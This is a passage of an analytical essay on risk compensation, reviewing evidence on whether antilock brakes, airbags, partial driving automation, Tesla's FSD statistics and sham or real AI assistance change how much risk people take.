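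The rise in rollovers is harder to explain. Evans cites a study of fatal crashes that found more deaths among people in cars with antilock brakes but fewer among other road users. Drivers may have compensated for the brakes by going faster. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, observed the speeds of passing cars, found no sign of this, and concluded that compensation could not explain an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes. That conclusion is too strong, because drivers can take more risk without speeding. Winston and colleagues, for example, cite a report that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

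In 2002, Harless and Hoffer found that the added deaths in cars with antilock brakes occurred largely among drivers who had been drinking. They took this as strong evidence of people misusing the brakes, since compensation ought to appear among sober drivers too. Antilock brakes need firm, steady pressure on the pedal, but drivers who had learned on older cars were used to pumping it. Drunk drivers may be especially likely to misuse the brakes in an emergency. The British research organisation TRL likewise found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with antilock brakes, even when they knew about the brakes. It suggested that younger men might do better because they are stronger.

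If misuse explains the added deaths, they happened because some drivers could not use the assistance properly, not because riskier people chose the cars or drivers accepted more risk. The remedy would be training or a better design, and warning drivers against overconfidence would achieve little.

### How much can a null result prove?

Winston and colleagues tried to separate selection from behaviour with data on individual drivers, including many who had not crashed. They surveyed drivers in Washington State and matched the answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. Of the 1,307 drivers in the sample, 271 switched from a car without an airbag to one with an airbag, and 270 switched to one with antilock brakes.

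Winston and colleagues first asked who acquired the devices. Married drivers were more likely to have both, and drivers with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Drivers whom insurers would consider riskier, based on their traffic violations, age, sex and income, were no more likely to buy either. The researchers concluded that the devices attracted safety-conscious people. This is plausible, but marriage and education are rough measures of caution. After the statistical model accounted for the traits in the survey, the unmeasured traits associated with having an airbag were also associated with slightly more collisions, although this link was not significant.

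They then asked whether the devices changed the risk of an accident and found no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Because airbags and antilock brakes should have made people safer, they inferred that drivers had offset the benefit by driving more aggressively.

That inference needs much more precise data than they had. Of the 646 accidents in the original sample, 614 damaged only property and 16 caused an evident injury or worse. If the 271 drivers who switched to airbags were typical, they would account for about three of those 16 accidents, some of which would have happened before the switch. The best estimate was that an airbag cut the risk of at least an evident injury by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a cut of about 70% to a rise of about 30%, which is consistent with either a large benefit and no compensation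 by drivers or airbags making their owners worse off.

The conclusion also depends on how much airbags would have helped if nobody had changed how they drove. Winston and colleagues compare their best estimate of 20% with a government forecast of up to 40% and conclude that compensation was "considerable". But elsewhere they give 40% as the forecast for deaths and 20% as the forecast for injuries. If 20% is the right benchmark for injuries, their estimate matches the forecast and there is no shortfall to attribute to compensation. Early forecasts of the reduction in deaths were also too high. NHTSA estimated in 1992 and 1994 that airbags were reducing drivers' risk of death by 11% and 10%.

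Collision figures are a better test, because airbags cannot prevent collisions and aggressive driving should cause more of them. The estimated effect of airbags was a decrease in collisions, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase. So the study is compatible with compensation but provides little evidence for it.

The researchers also had to adjust for who chose the devices. They needed something that affects whether a driver has an airbag but has no other connection with whether the driver crashes. They used insurance discounts for airbags and whether the driver had owned another car with one. The second is doubtful, because someone who keeps buying cars with airbags may well be a cautious driver. Two of the three researchers, Maheshri and Winston, have since become much more sceptical of this kind of evidence. They write that the search for a credible variable of this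 sort in road-safety research "remains a largely unfulfilled endeavor", although they still cite their earlier finding as a sign that drivers appeared to compensate.

### A device that worked

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Evaluations have found that it reduces most kinds of accident, especially those where a single car leaves the road. This counts against any general rule that drivers offset the benefit of crash-prevention devices by taking more risks.

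The Taiwanese records suggest the same. Hoy and colleagues classed a car as having high-quality brakes only if it had stability control and several related systems as well as antilock brakes. These cars had fewer claims for injuries to other people. That could be because careful drivers buy them, but owners who switched to one were also more likely to go from having a claim to having none. Even if these owners became somewhat less careful, that did not cancel the whole benefit of the brakes. The earlier caution about people who replace a car after a crash also applies here if those people are especially keen on better brakes.

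Stability control may have succeeded where antilock brakes disappointed because it works without the driver having to learn anything, whereas antilock brakes depend on the driver pressing the pedal correctly. This seems more likely than drivers noticing one device and ignoring the other, since they rarely feel either at work on an ordinary trip. It would also fit Harless and Hoffer's explanation of the deaths among drinking drivers.

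### Randomising the offer and then the product

Random assignment in the Munich trial removed selection, so the trial could measure how the brakes changed behaviour but not who would have chosen them. Karlan and Zinman (2009) measured both selection and changes in behaviour in an experiment with a South African lender.

The lender mailed loan offers to about 58,000 former clients, with interest rates chosen at random. After people accepted the advertised rate, the lender unexpectedly lowered it for some of them, also at random. Some borrowers who paid the low rate had therefore been offered it by letter, while others had agreed to pay more. Their loans were identical, so if the second group defaulted more often, high advertised rates must attract riskier borrowers. Among people who accepted the high rate, some paid it and others got the low one. Both groups were the same kind of people, so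 any difference in their defaults comes from the terms of the loan.

A lower rate also makes a loan easier to repay, whatever the borrower's intentions. The lender therefore promised some borrowers, again chosen at random, good rates on future loans if they repaid the current one. That changed the incentive to repay without changing the current payments. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of selection.

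A deployer could do the same with an assistant by varying its advertised and actual abilities separately. Suppose it invites many people at random to try one of two coding assistants. The basic one explains and corrects code, and the advanced one builds whole applications. Everyone who signs up for the advanced assistant gets it. Of those who sign up for the basic one, a third get it, a third get the advanced one without being told, and a third get the advanced one and are told. The table gives invented results.

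| Advertised | Received | Do users know what they have? | Harms per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | Yes | 20 |
| Basic | Advanced | No | 12 |
| Basic | Advanced | Yes | 17 |
| Advanced | Advanced | Yes | 25 |

Each row differs from the one above in a single respect. The better model prevents 8 harms per 1,000 users when people don't know they have it. When they do know, they check less or attempt more, which adds 5 harms per 1,000. Advertising the advanced assistant attracts people who suffer or cause another 8 per 1,000. A deployer that compared only the first and last rows would conclude that the advanced model was more dangerous, even though it makes the people who signed up for the basic one safer.

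Records of what people attempted could show how much of the 5 is due to task expansion and how much to reduced care. The deployer should also follow up with the people who declined the invitation. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the extra users the stronger advertisement attracted would have been safer without it.

Some users will notice an unannounced improvement within minutes, and then the second row no longer isolates the direct help. People who get an unexpected upgrade may also stick to the modest tasks they signed up for, so the gap between the last two rows may reflect users' plans as well as their personal risk.

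It also cannot detect selection on moral hazard, in which the advanced assistant appeals most to people whose care will drop most. To detect that, the deployer would have to give the basic model to some of the people who signed up for the advanced one. The deployer should tell them, since they might otherwise trust the basic model with work it cannot do. For example, it could ask a random half of them to use the basic model for a month before they get the advanced one.

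Serious harms are also rare, as the 16 injury accidents in Washington State illustrate. A deployer would need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 17 and 25 harms per 1,000 users. For a harm ten times rarer, it would need about 50,000. A smaller deployer could measure something more common, such as how often users test code before putting it online, but it would need separate evidence that untested code leads to harm.

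## Do drivers take more risks with partial automation?

Drivers notice partial automation whenever it is on, unlike airbags or antilock brakes, which they rarely notice on an ordinary trip. Its two main parts are adaptive cruise control, which keeps to a speed the driver has chosen and slows down for the car in front, and lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Hedlund's conditions suggest that many drivers will compensate, because they notice the help, are free to look away and may well want to. There is fairly good evidence that some do take less care. It is much harder to tell whether people make riskier trips because of the help, or whether they crash more often overall.

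### Speed

The clearest measurements are of speeding. For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) lent 40 drivers from the Boston area a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, where drivers can choose their own speed, the likelihood of speeding was 95% with adaptive cruise control and 77% with manual driving. Adding lane centring to the cruise control made little difference, raising the likelihood to 96%. When drivers did speed, they also went slightly faster with the systems on.

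The researchers supplied the cars, so the result can't be due to riskier people buying them. The drivers still chose when to switch the systems on, and people tend to use cruise control when there is no queue ahead. Looking only at free-flowing traffic removes this problem, which is the most obvious one.

In *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, estimated that the extra speed could raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, if nothing else changes. Speeding drivers averaged about 8 mph over the limit in 55 mph zones, and the systems added a little over 1 mph. The estimate applies a common formula for crash outcomes to that increase.

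But adaptive cruise control also tends to keep a longer gap than most people do and responds sooner when the car ahead slows down. Suppose this would cut the risk of a fatal crash by 20% at an unchanged speed. If the extra speed raises the risk by 10%, the overall cut would be 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), so driving faster would cancel two fifths of the benefit. A cut of only about 9% at an unchanged speed would be enough to offset the extra speed. The researchers did not study crashes, so they couldn't tell whether the system reduces the risk by that much.

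Some of the speeding may also come from how cruise control works rather than from a greater appetite for risk. In both cars the driver could change the set speed by 5 mph with one press of a button, so someone who wanted to do 62 in a 60 mph zone might have settled for 65. Cruise control also holds a speed more steadily than a person does. A driver who aims for 58 in a 55 mph zone and drifts between 53 and 63 is speeding part of the time, but with cruise control set to 58 the same driver is speeding all the time.

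### Attention

Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four sets of recordings of people driving in everyday traffic. Drivers did secondary tasks (anything other than driving, such as using a phone) more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when they had it but left it off.

Most other research suggests the same. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review for the British government, covers 59 studies of partial automation. In one of them, experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else with the system on as when driving by hand, while newcomers tended to be more cautious. But Tesla owners in one study kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. In another study, drivers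 were slightly less inclined to do visually distracting things, such as texting, when using partial automation.

Drivers' own accounts differ a lot between systems. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. The table adds details about the systems and their owners from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

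| System | Users comfortable treating it as self-driving | Hands on the wheel | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 53% | Not needed for long periods | Mostly men, mostly over 50 |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | Needed almost all the time | Mostly men, a quarter under 35 |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% | Needed almost all the time | Similar numbers of men and women, all ages |

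Super Cruise users were also the most likely to believe that an activity they considered unsafe with the system off was safe with it on. The system's design may have encouraged this belief, and so may General Motors' advertisements, which showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song.

The owners also differ, so selection could explain part of the gap. People who already wanted to do other things while driving might have been especially keen to buy a hands-free car. That would be selection on moral hazard, and a survey of existing owners can't distinguish it from an effect of the design. Reckless young men choosing these cars is an unlikely explanation, since the most relaxed group was mostly over 50.

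Feeling comfortable is also different from acting on it. Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users reported that their system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Both systems lock out drivers who keep ignoring warnings, although some of the users who reported a lockout had confused it with a brief suspension.

### When drivers switch it on

Comparing the same driver with automation on and off controls for differences between people, but not for when drivers choose to use it. A driver may switch it on because the road is empty and dull, and people are also more likely to yawn and reach for their phones on such roads.

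Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) worked around this problem in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They gave cars with partial automation to 30 people who had never used it, and filmed their motorway commutes around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers had to leave the automation off. The researchers could therefore compare automated driving both with manual driving that the drivers had chosen and with manual driving that the study required.

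Drivers showed more signs of tiredness, such as yawning and heavy eyelids, when using automation than when they had chosen to drive by hand, but no more than on the days without automation. Fidgeting followed the same pattern. Cooper and colleagues concluded that drivers had used automation in situations where they were already likely to be tired, and that it had not made them tired.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a driver spends half the time on quiet roads, looking tired for 4% of it, and half on busy roads, looking tired for 1% of it. Automation has no effect on tiredness, but the driver uses it for 95% of the quiet driving and 50% of the busy driving. The driver will then look tired 3.0% of the time with automation on and 1.3% with it off. Comparing only these two figures would suggest that automation more than doubles tiredness. On a day without automation,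 the driver would look tired 2.5% of the time, so comparing 3.0% with that figure is much less misleading. This comparison is still slightly biased against automation, because the day without it includes more busy driving than the driving done with automation on. That bias makes it more impressive that Cooper and colleagues found no difference.

They also found that drivers used automation less as traffic, bad weather or roadworks made driving more demanding. If people mainly used automation to attempt harder driving, we would expect the opposite. Listening to the radio was the only secondary task that was more common with automation.

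However, these drivers may have been more careful than most. The researchers had trained them, excluded anyone who had been at fault in an accident in the previous two years, and analysed only daytime commutes. Drivers also showed signs of relaxing over time. Among those warned for looking away or not holding the wheel firmly enough, warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, report that secondary tasks also became more common, but this did not depend on whether automation was in use, so drivers may simply have been getting used to the cars.

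These results make Klauer and colleagues' comparison less alarming, because their drivers also chose when to use the automation. But 30 beginners commuting to work can't show how people drive after years with a system. The most likely explanation for all the evidence is that experienced users pay less attention with automation on, but simple comparisons exaggerate the effect.

Much of the other research can't show whether drivers take more risks with partial automation. According to a Department for Transport review, many studies observed only one drive, often with a researcher present, and told people when to use the system. People probably behave better under those conditions, and they can't choose when to use the system. Most of the real-world studies had between 20 and 100 participants, and none of the studies reported checking in advance whether it had enough people to detect a meaningful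 effect, so a finding of no difference is weak evidence that there is none. Newer systems, which can start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves, may also affect drivers differently, according to the review.

The drivers who use automation most may also be the ones who pay the least attention. In some of the studies, drivers who distrusted a system used it less. In another, drivers who trusted the system more and understood it less were more likely to do other things at the wheel. If both patterns hold among ordinary owners, trusting drivers account for a disproportionate share of automated miles, and an average across all owners will understate how inattentive drivers are during a typical automated mile.

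### Tired and drunk drivers

The research so far covers trips that people would probably have made anyway. Some people may also set out tired or drunk because they expect the car to help.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, is working with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on a study of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The foundation describes the study in *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025). One aim is to find out whether drivers deliberately switch automation on when they are getting drowsy or about to do something distracting. The foundation does not appear to have published any results.

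Even good results would not show whether automation leads people to take additional trips. To find out, researchers would need to count how often people drive late at night before and after they get the system, and compare the change with that among similar people who don't get it.

Automation does not necessarily increase harm when tired people use it. If it cut the risk of a drowsy trip by a third, the number of drowsy trips would have to rise by more than half for total harm to increase. But automation may also make tired drivers sleepier. The Department for Transport describes a Swedish motorway study in which partial automation increased sleepiness mainly at night, with little or no effect during the day. If that is typical, automation adds to drowsiness mainly when drowsiness is already most dangerous.

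We don't know how many people fall asleep while using partial automation. In a survey of 1,137 users that the review also covers, 1% (about 11 people) admitted to doing so at least occasionally, but others may not have wanted to admit it.

In September 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that NBC News had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen of them had appeared that year, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026). Congressman Krishnamoorthi wanted regulators to establish whether Tesla's safeguards were adequate.

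The videos show that some drivers sleep while using partial automation, but we can't calculate a rate from them. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the total distance owners had driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD), the more capable of Tesla's two systems, but nobody knows how many of those miles they slept through. Most sleeping drivers presumably aren't filmed.

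Comparing these videos with videos of ordinary cars would not help much either. A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car usually leaves the lane within seconds, before anyone can film it. Automation can keep the car moving long enough for someone in the next lane to film the driver. Automation would therefore lead to more videos even if it saved lives and no more people fell asleep.

The October 2026 crash in California, in which a Tesla hit a patrol car, is also difficult to interpret. It happened at about 11:45 p.m., and KQED reports that the car drove past flares and cones officers had set out around an earlier crash. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* shows that news reports disagreed about whether it was active. CBS Sacramento first reported that police had not determined whether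 FSD was on and later that it was, while NBC Bay Area reported that this was still unknown. Even if FSD was on, that would not show that the driver made the trip because of it.

For drunk driving, there is little evidence beyond individual cases like the Philadelphia crash, which have the same limitation.

A deployer can also influence when tired people use its system. Krishnamoorthi's letter cites a *Wired* report that Tesla had begun showing drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". He argued that offering help to a driver the car has identified as drowsy is very different from offering it to an alert driver who has drifted in the lane, because FSD needs constant supervision. The message might still reduce harm if the driver would otherwise keep driving manually, but it could increase harm if the driver would otherwise have stopped.

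### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Even if drivers become less careful, the automation's direct help might outweigh that, so we also need to look at crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It compared cars that had partial automation with cars of the same make that had only simpler safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

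On motorways and other limited-access roads, where drivers are meant to use Nissan's partial automation, Rogues with the system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone. On roads with limits of 35 mph or less, they had 43% fewer, even though drivers rarely use partial automation there. IIHS (2024) notes that below 37 mph the Nissan system centres the car in its lane only when it is following another vehicle. A system that is usually off can't prevent that many crashes, so the cars or their drivers must have differed in some other way.

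Crashes in which cars left their lanes followed the same pattern. They were 25% less common on limited-access roads and 31% less common on the slow roads, compared with Rogues that had only lane departure prevention.

The slow-road figures are good evidence that something other than automation is involved, but we can't use them to work out how much of the motorway difference to remove. We have no reason to think that differences between cars and drivers matter equally on both kinds of road. A careful driver might avoid many crashes at town junctions and few on a motorway. If these differences did cut rear-end crashes by 43% everywhere, we would expect the equipped cars to have 57 motorway crashes for every 100 among the others. They actually had 74, which is 30% more than expected. That would suggest the system causes crashes, but the conclusion is too strong without evidence that the 43%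 applies to motorways.

Headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of that period had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have better ones. On limited-access roads in the dark, cars with the system had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes, a bigger difference than across all hours. But better headlights can't easily explain fewer crashes in daylight. People who pay for a premium package may also be more careful, older or less likely to drive in heavy traffic. If they are more careful, this is advantageous selection, as with the Taiwanese owners whose cars had more airbags.

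In BMWs, partial automation was not associated with significantly fewer lane-departure crashes. Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes in the real world. Her study could have missed an effect, because she could not tell whether the system was on when a car crashed, and IIHS notes that most drivers use it only occasionally. If a system halved crashes while it was on, but people used it for a fifth of their motorway miles, motorway crashes would fall by only 10%. A study could easily miss a decrease or an increase of that size. The cars are also old now, and newer systems may work better.

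Automatic emergency braking has a much better safety record than partial automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, found that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. The reduction was 13% for BMWs and Minis with these features and 25% for those that also had adaptive cruise control, although careful buyers may have been more likely to choose adaptive cruise control. Partial automation brought no significant further reduction for the Rogues or for the BMWs and Minis.

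The difference makes sense given how drivers use the two technologies. Emergency braking does nothing until a crash is likely, and most people leave it on all the time, so it gives them no spare time to fill and no decision about when to use it. Partial automation works throughout the trip and leaves the driver with a dull task, so its effect depends much more on what the driver does.

### The dispute over Tesla's figures

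Tesla's executives have made far stronger claims about safety. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) examined the calculation and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review it. Ten considered the statistics misleading marketing.

The largest error came from comparing different kinds of crash. Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag went off, but compared them with a national figure for all crashes that required a tow, many of which are too minor to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used airbag crashes for both, Tesla's apparent advantage fell from about ten times to about three.

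Even that figure does not isolate the effect of the software. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lacked features such as automatic emergency braking. Drivers also used FSD mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla later removed its older Autopilot system from the comparison and reduced its claim to about seven times, a figure that still appears in its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla also showed its own statistics to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands while seeking approval in Europe.

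Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is better. The trade site EVwire gives European figures of 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million km without it, so the collision rate was 4.1 times as high without FSD. For an earlier version of this comparison, zecar reports that Tesla counted both kinds of driving in the same countries over the same period, and that the cars driven by hand had their active safety features on. This removes most of the problem of old cars. With only 12 collisions in the FSD group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about two to eight, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

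FSD may still look safer because drivers use it more on safer roads, a problem that Cooper and colleagues dealt with by choosing days at random. Suppose that Teslas have 0.2 collisions per million km on motorways and 0.8 in towns, whether or not FSD is on. If 90% of the distance with FSD on is on motorways, but only 30% of the distance with it off, the overall rates will be 0.26 with FSD and 0.62 without. FSD will look 2.4 times safer, although it has prevented no collisions.

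Tesla's claim of five times fewer collisions off the highway only partly answers this objection, because towns have easy streets as well as hard ones, and drivers often take over when traffic gets complicated. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while federal rules require companies to report crashes if the system was on within the 30 seconds before. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash that FSD helped to cause, Tesla counts it as a manual-driving crash, which makes FSD look safer and manual driving look more dangerous.

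Outsiders can't correct for this with public data. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators pointed out that the federal regulator does not make companies report how many miles their cars travel, so outsiders can't calculate crashes per mile. The senators also worried that exaggerated statistics could encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much.

Selection could also make FSD look worse than it is. If tired and drunk drivers are especially likely to switch it on, its record includes people who would have crashed more often in any car. A low average collision rate would not show that these drivers are safe, though. Drive Tesla Canada reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles. Suppose people who were asleep or drunk drove one in every thousand of those miles and had a major collision every 100,000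 miles. They would crash more than 50 times as often per mile as the average user but account for only 44 of the 830 collisions.

Tesla could get a better answer from its own records by counting collisions per owner instead of per mile. Americans can subscribe to FSD for $99 a month, so the company could offer free months to randomly chosen owners and count all their collisions, whether FSD was on or off. The result wouldn't depend on which stretches of road people drove by hand or when they took over, and it would include any harm from extra trips. The trial would need a very large number of owners, but Tesla has millions of cars on the road.

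The Department for Transport also wants researchers to compare crashes and near misses among people who do and don't use these systems, ideally with help from insurers. Insurers know who crashed, but they would also need carmakers' records of when the automation was on to tell whether riskier drivers choose these systems or drivers take more risks when using them.

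## Does merely believing that an AI is helping change how much risk people take?

Drivers who treat partial automation as self-driving are responding to what they believe the car can do, which may differ from what it does. Comparing drivers with and without the system can't separate the effect of this belief from the effect of the help. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo to isolate the effect of expectation. A few researchers have used sham AI assistance in the same way.

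### A device that did nothing

In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted people with a cap of electrodes and told them an AI would use their brain activity to tune inaudible sounds that would sharpen their thinking. The cap recorded brain activity, but there were no sounds. Each person played 20 rounds of a card game with the device supposedly on and 20 with it off. Half played the "on" rounds first.

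The game was a version of the Columbia Card Task, a common laboratory measure of risk-taking. Players turn over cards one at a time and can stop whenever they like. Most cards win 10 or 30 points, but either one or three lose 250 or 750 points. The more cards people turn over before stopping, the more risk they take. The researchers showed the cards face up for a second, then shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. This made the device seem useful, because sharper thinking might help a person keep track of the loss cards.

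In fact, which cards people chose made no difference. In 13 of every 20 rounds, the computer put the loss cards last, so players could safely turn over almost the whole deck. The other 7 rounds always ended in a loss. These rounds gave only a minimum for how many cards a player would have turned over, and the statistical analysis allowed for this.

Before playing, participants estimated their scores on a scale from 0 to 930. On average, they expected 480 points with the device on and 347 with it off. The researchers recruited 30 people but analysed data from 27, because one withdrew consent and two had no recorded expectations.

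Villa and colleagues found no clear effect of the device on the average number of cards people turned over. But people who expected to gain more points from the device increased their risk-taking more when they thought it was on. The estimated effect was 0.72 cards (95% interval 0.12 to 1.32), or 0.15 in standardised units. This is small compared with the standardised effect of having one loss card in the deck instead of three, which was 0.78.

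Aalto University's press release, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, makes the broader claim that people are "more inclined to take risks when they believe they are enhanced". The experiment supports this only for people with high expectations.

### How far the card game carries

The average effect could be larger than the researchers thought. They concluded that any difference between the conditions was less than one card and negligible. But their model coded the conditions as 1 and −1, so the difference is twice the estimate they reported, or about 0.8 more cards with the device on, with an interval from 0.4 fewer to 2.0 more. People turned over 18 to 19 cards on average, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a rise of about a tenth.

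The link with expectations is also uncertain, because the researchers did not assign expectations at random. Players score by turning over cards, so someone who already planned to play more boldly with the device on would expect a higher score because of that plan. Adding expectations to the statistical model also did not improve its predictions.

It is also doubtful that people still believed in the device after using it. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the device improved performance averaged 4.8 before the game and 4.4 afterwards. Villa and colleagues compared participants' answers with 3, which they treated as neutral, but the midpoint of the scale is 4. With 27 people, an average of 4.4 is not clearly above 4.

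The players may not have cared much about losing, either. They expected to earn between nothing and €10 depending on their points, although everyone actually received a flat rate. If one of 27 cards subtracts 750 points and the rest add 10 each, a player who can only guess should not turn over any, because even the first card loses 18 points on average. Yet in rounds with 750-point losses, people turned over an average of 18 cards. They may have thought they could follow the shuffle without help, or they may have learned from the many rigged wins that taking risks worked. Either way, we can learn little from their choices about what someone with chest pain would do after consulting a chatbot.

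The experiment shows that believing an AI is helping could plausibly change how much risk people take even when it gives no real help. They would then take extra risk without any added protection. If the link between expectations and risk-taking is real, it could also lead to selection on moral hazard, because the people who expect the most from an assistant are probably the most eager to get one.

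### Higher hopes, similar behaviour

Other sham-AI experiments have found large effects on expectations and much smaller ones on behaviour. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles and some were told that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them. This raised their expectations but had no significant effect on error rates. In the second experiment, people also thought afterwards that they had done better with the AI.

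People warned that an AI had made earlier users perform worse still tended to expect to do better with it in a study by Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), *AI enhances our performance*. The researchers gave this warning to about half of the participants, adding that the AI was unreliable and risky and had made earlier users feel more stressed. The task was to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and the analysis of expectations covered 64 people.

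Participants responded slightly faster when they thought the AI was on (604 milliseconds against 611) and were slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%). A model of their decisions suggested that they took in information faster and required slightly more evidence before answering. If anything, the sham AI made them a little more cautious, although they faced no penalty for misidentifying a letter.

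Some people may not have taken in the warning. In an online follow-up with 90 people, Kloft and colleagues gave everyone the negative description but required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. People who didn't have to answer questions expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI on. Those who had to answer them expected only about 3 more, which was not clearly different from zero, but they still expected to be faster with the AI.

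More recently, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was improving it. On a scale from 1 to 7, expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6. Speed, accuracy and perceived workload did not change significantly. This doesn't contradict Kloft and colleagues, because 28 people are too few to detect improvements as small as the ones they found. The study also didn't directly test risk-taking, since a missed click had no consequences. Nobody appears to have repeated the card-game experiment in a laboratory or in everyday life.

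There is better evidence that the label "AI" can change decisions about money. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), people could take two boxes or only the second. The first box contained $1, and the second contained either $3 or nothing. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. When a random device had filled the second box, 15% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar. When people thought the second box contained $3 if an AI had predicted they would leave the first box behind, and nothing otherwise, between 42% and 45% gave it up, although no AI had predicted anything.

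This experiment was much larger than the card game, with 601 people in this part alone. But the supposed AI was predicting people's choices, not helping them, so we can't conclude that people would take more risks if they believed an AI was helping them. The effect also isn't specific to AI, since a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect in hypothetical versions of the choice.

### When the assistant gives an answer

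People who use a real AI assistant receive its advice as well as believing that an AI is helping them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a chatbot, which the researchers had chosen because it was nearly always wrong about these details.

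In one of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Without the chatbot, they declined to answer 41% of the questions and got 27% right. With it, they declined 8% and got 16% right. These figures imply an average loss over the six questions of about 3 cents without the chatbot and 36 cents with it. In an earlier experiment without money at stake, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

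Declining to answer is the cautious choice here, so this is good evidence that an assistant can lead people to take bad risks, at least when its advice is poor. Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the change to "merely having access" to AI, but most participants read its answers. A specific, fluent answer might persuade people whatever its source. The researchers would need to show another group the same answers, attributed to a person, to isolate the effect of believing they came from an AI.

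The risk of losing money did make people somewhat more careful. Those who could lose money consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.5 of the six questions and declined 8% of the questions, while those who couldn't consulted it on 5.3 and declined 2%. Larger losses might have a larger effect, but the study did not test this.

### Where the expectations come from

A description can be enough to raise expectations, as it was with the sham mouse. *Familiarity with ChatGPT Features Modifies Expectations and Learning Outcomes of Dental Students* likewise found that reading about the chatbot's features changed what students expected of it. A study of simple tasks suggests that experience doesn't always correct such expectations.

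Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked people to predict how long tasks such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you message would take with and without a chatbot. They then timed other people doing the same tasks. The predictions implied that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds and not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower, largely because typing or pasting a request took so long. People also overestimated how much mental effort it would save.

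Participants were fairly accurate about how long they would take on their own, so their error was mostly in what they expected from AI. They expected far less from a human helper, predicting that hypothetical help from a highly intelligent participant would save them only about 11 seconds.

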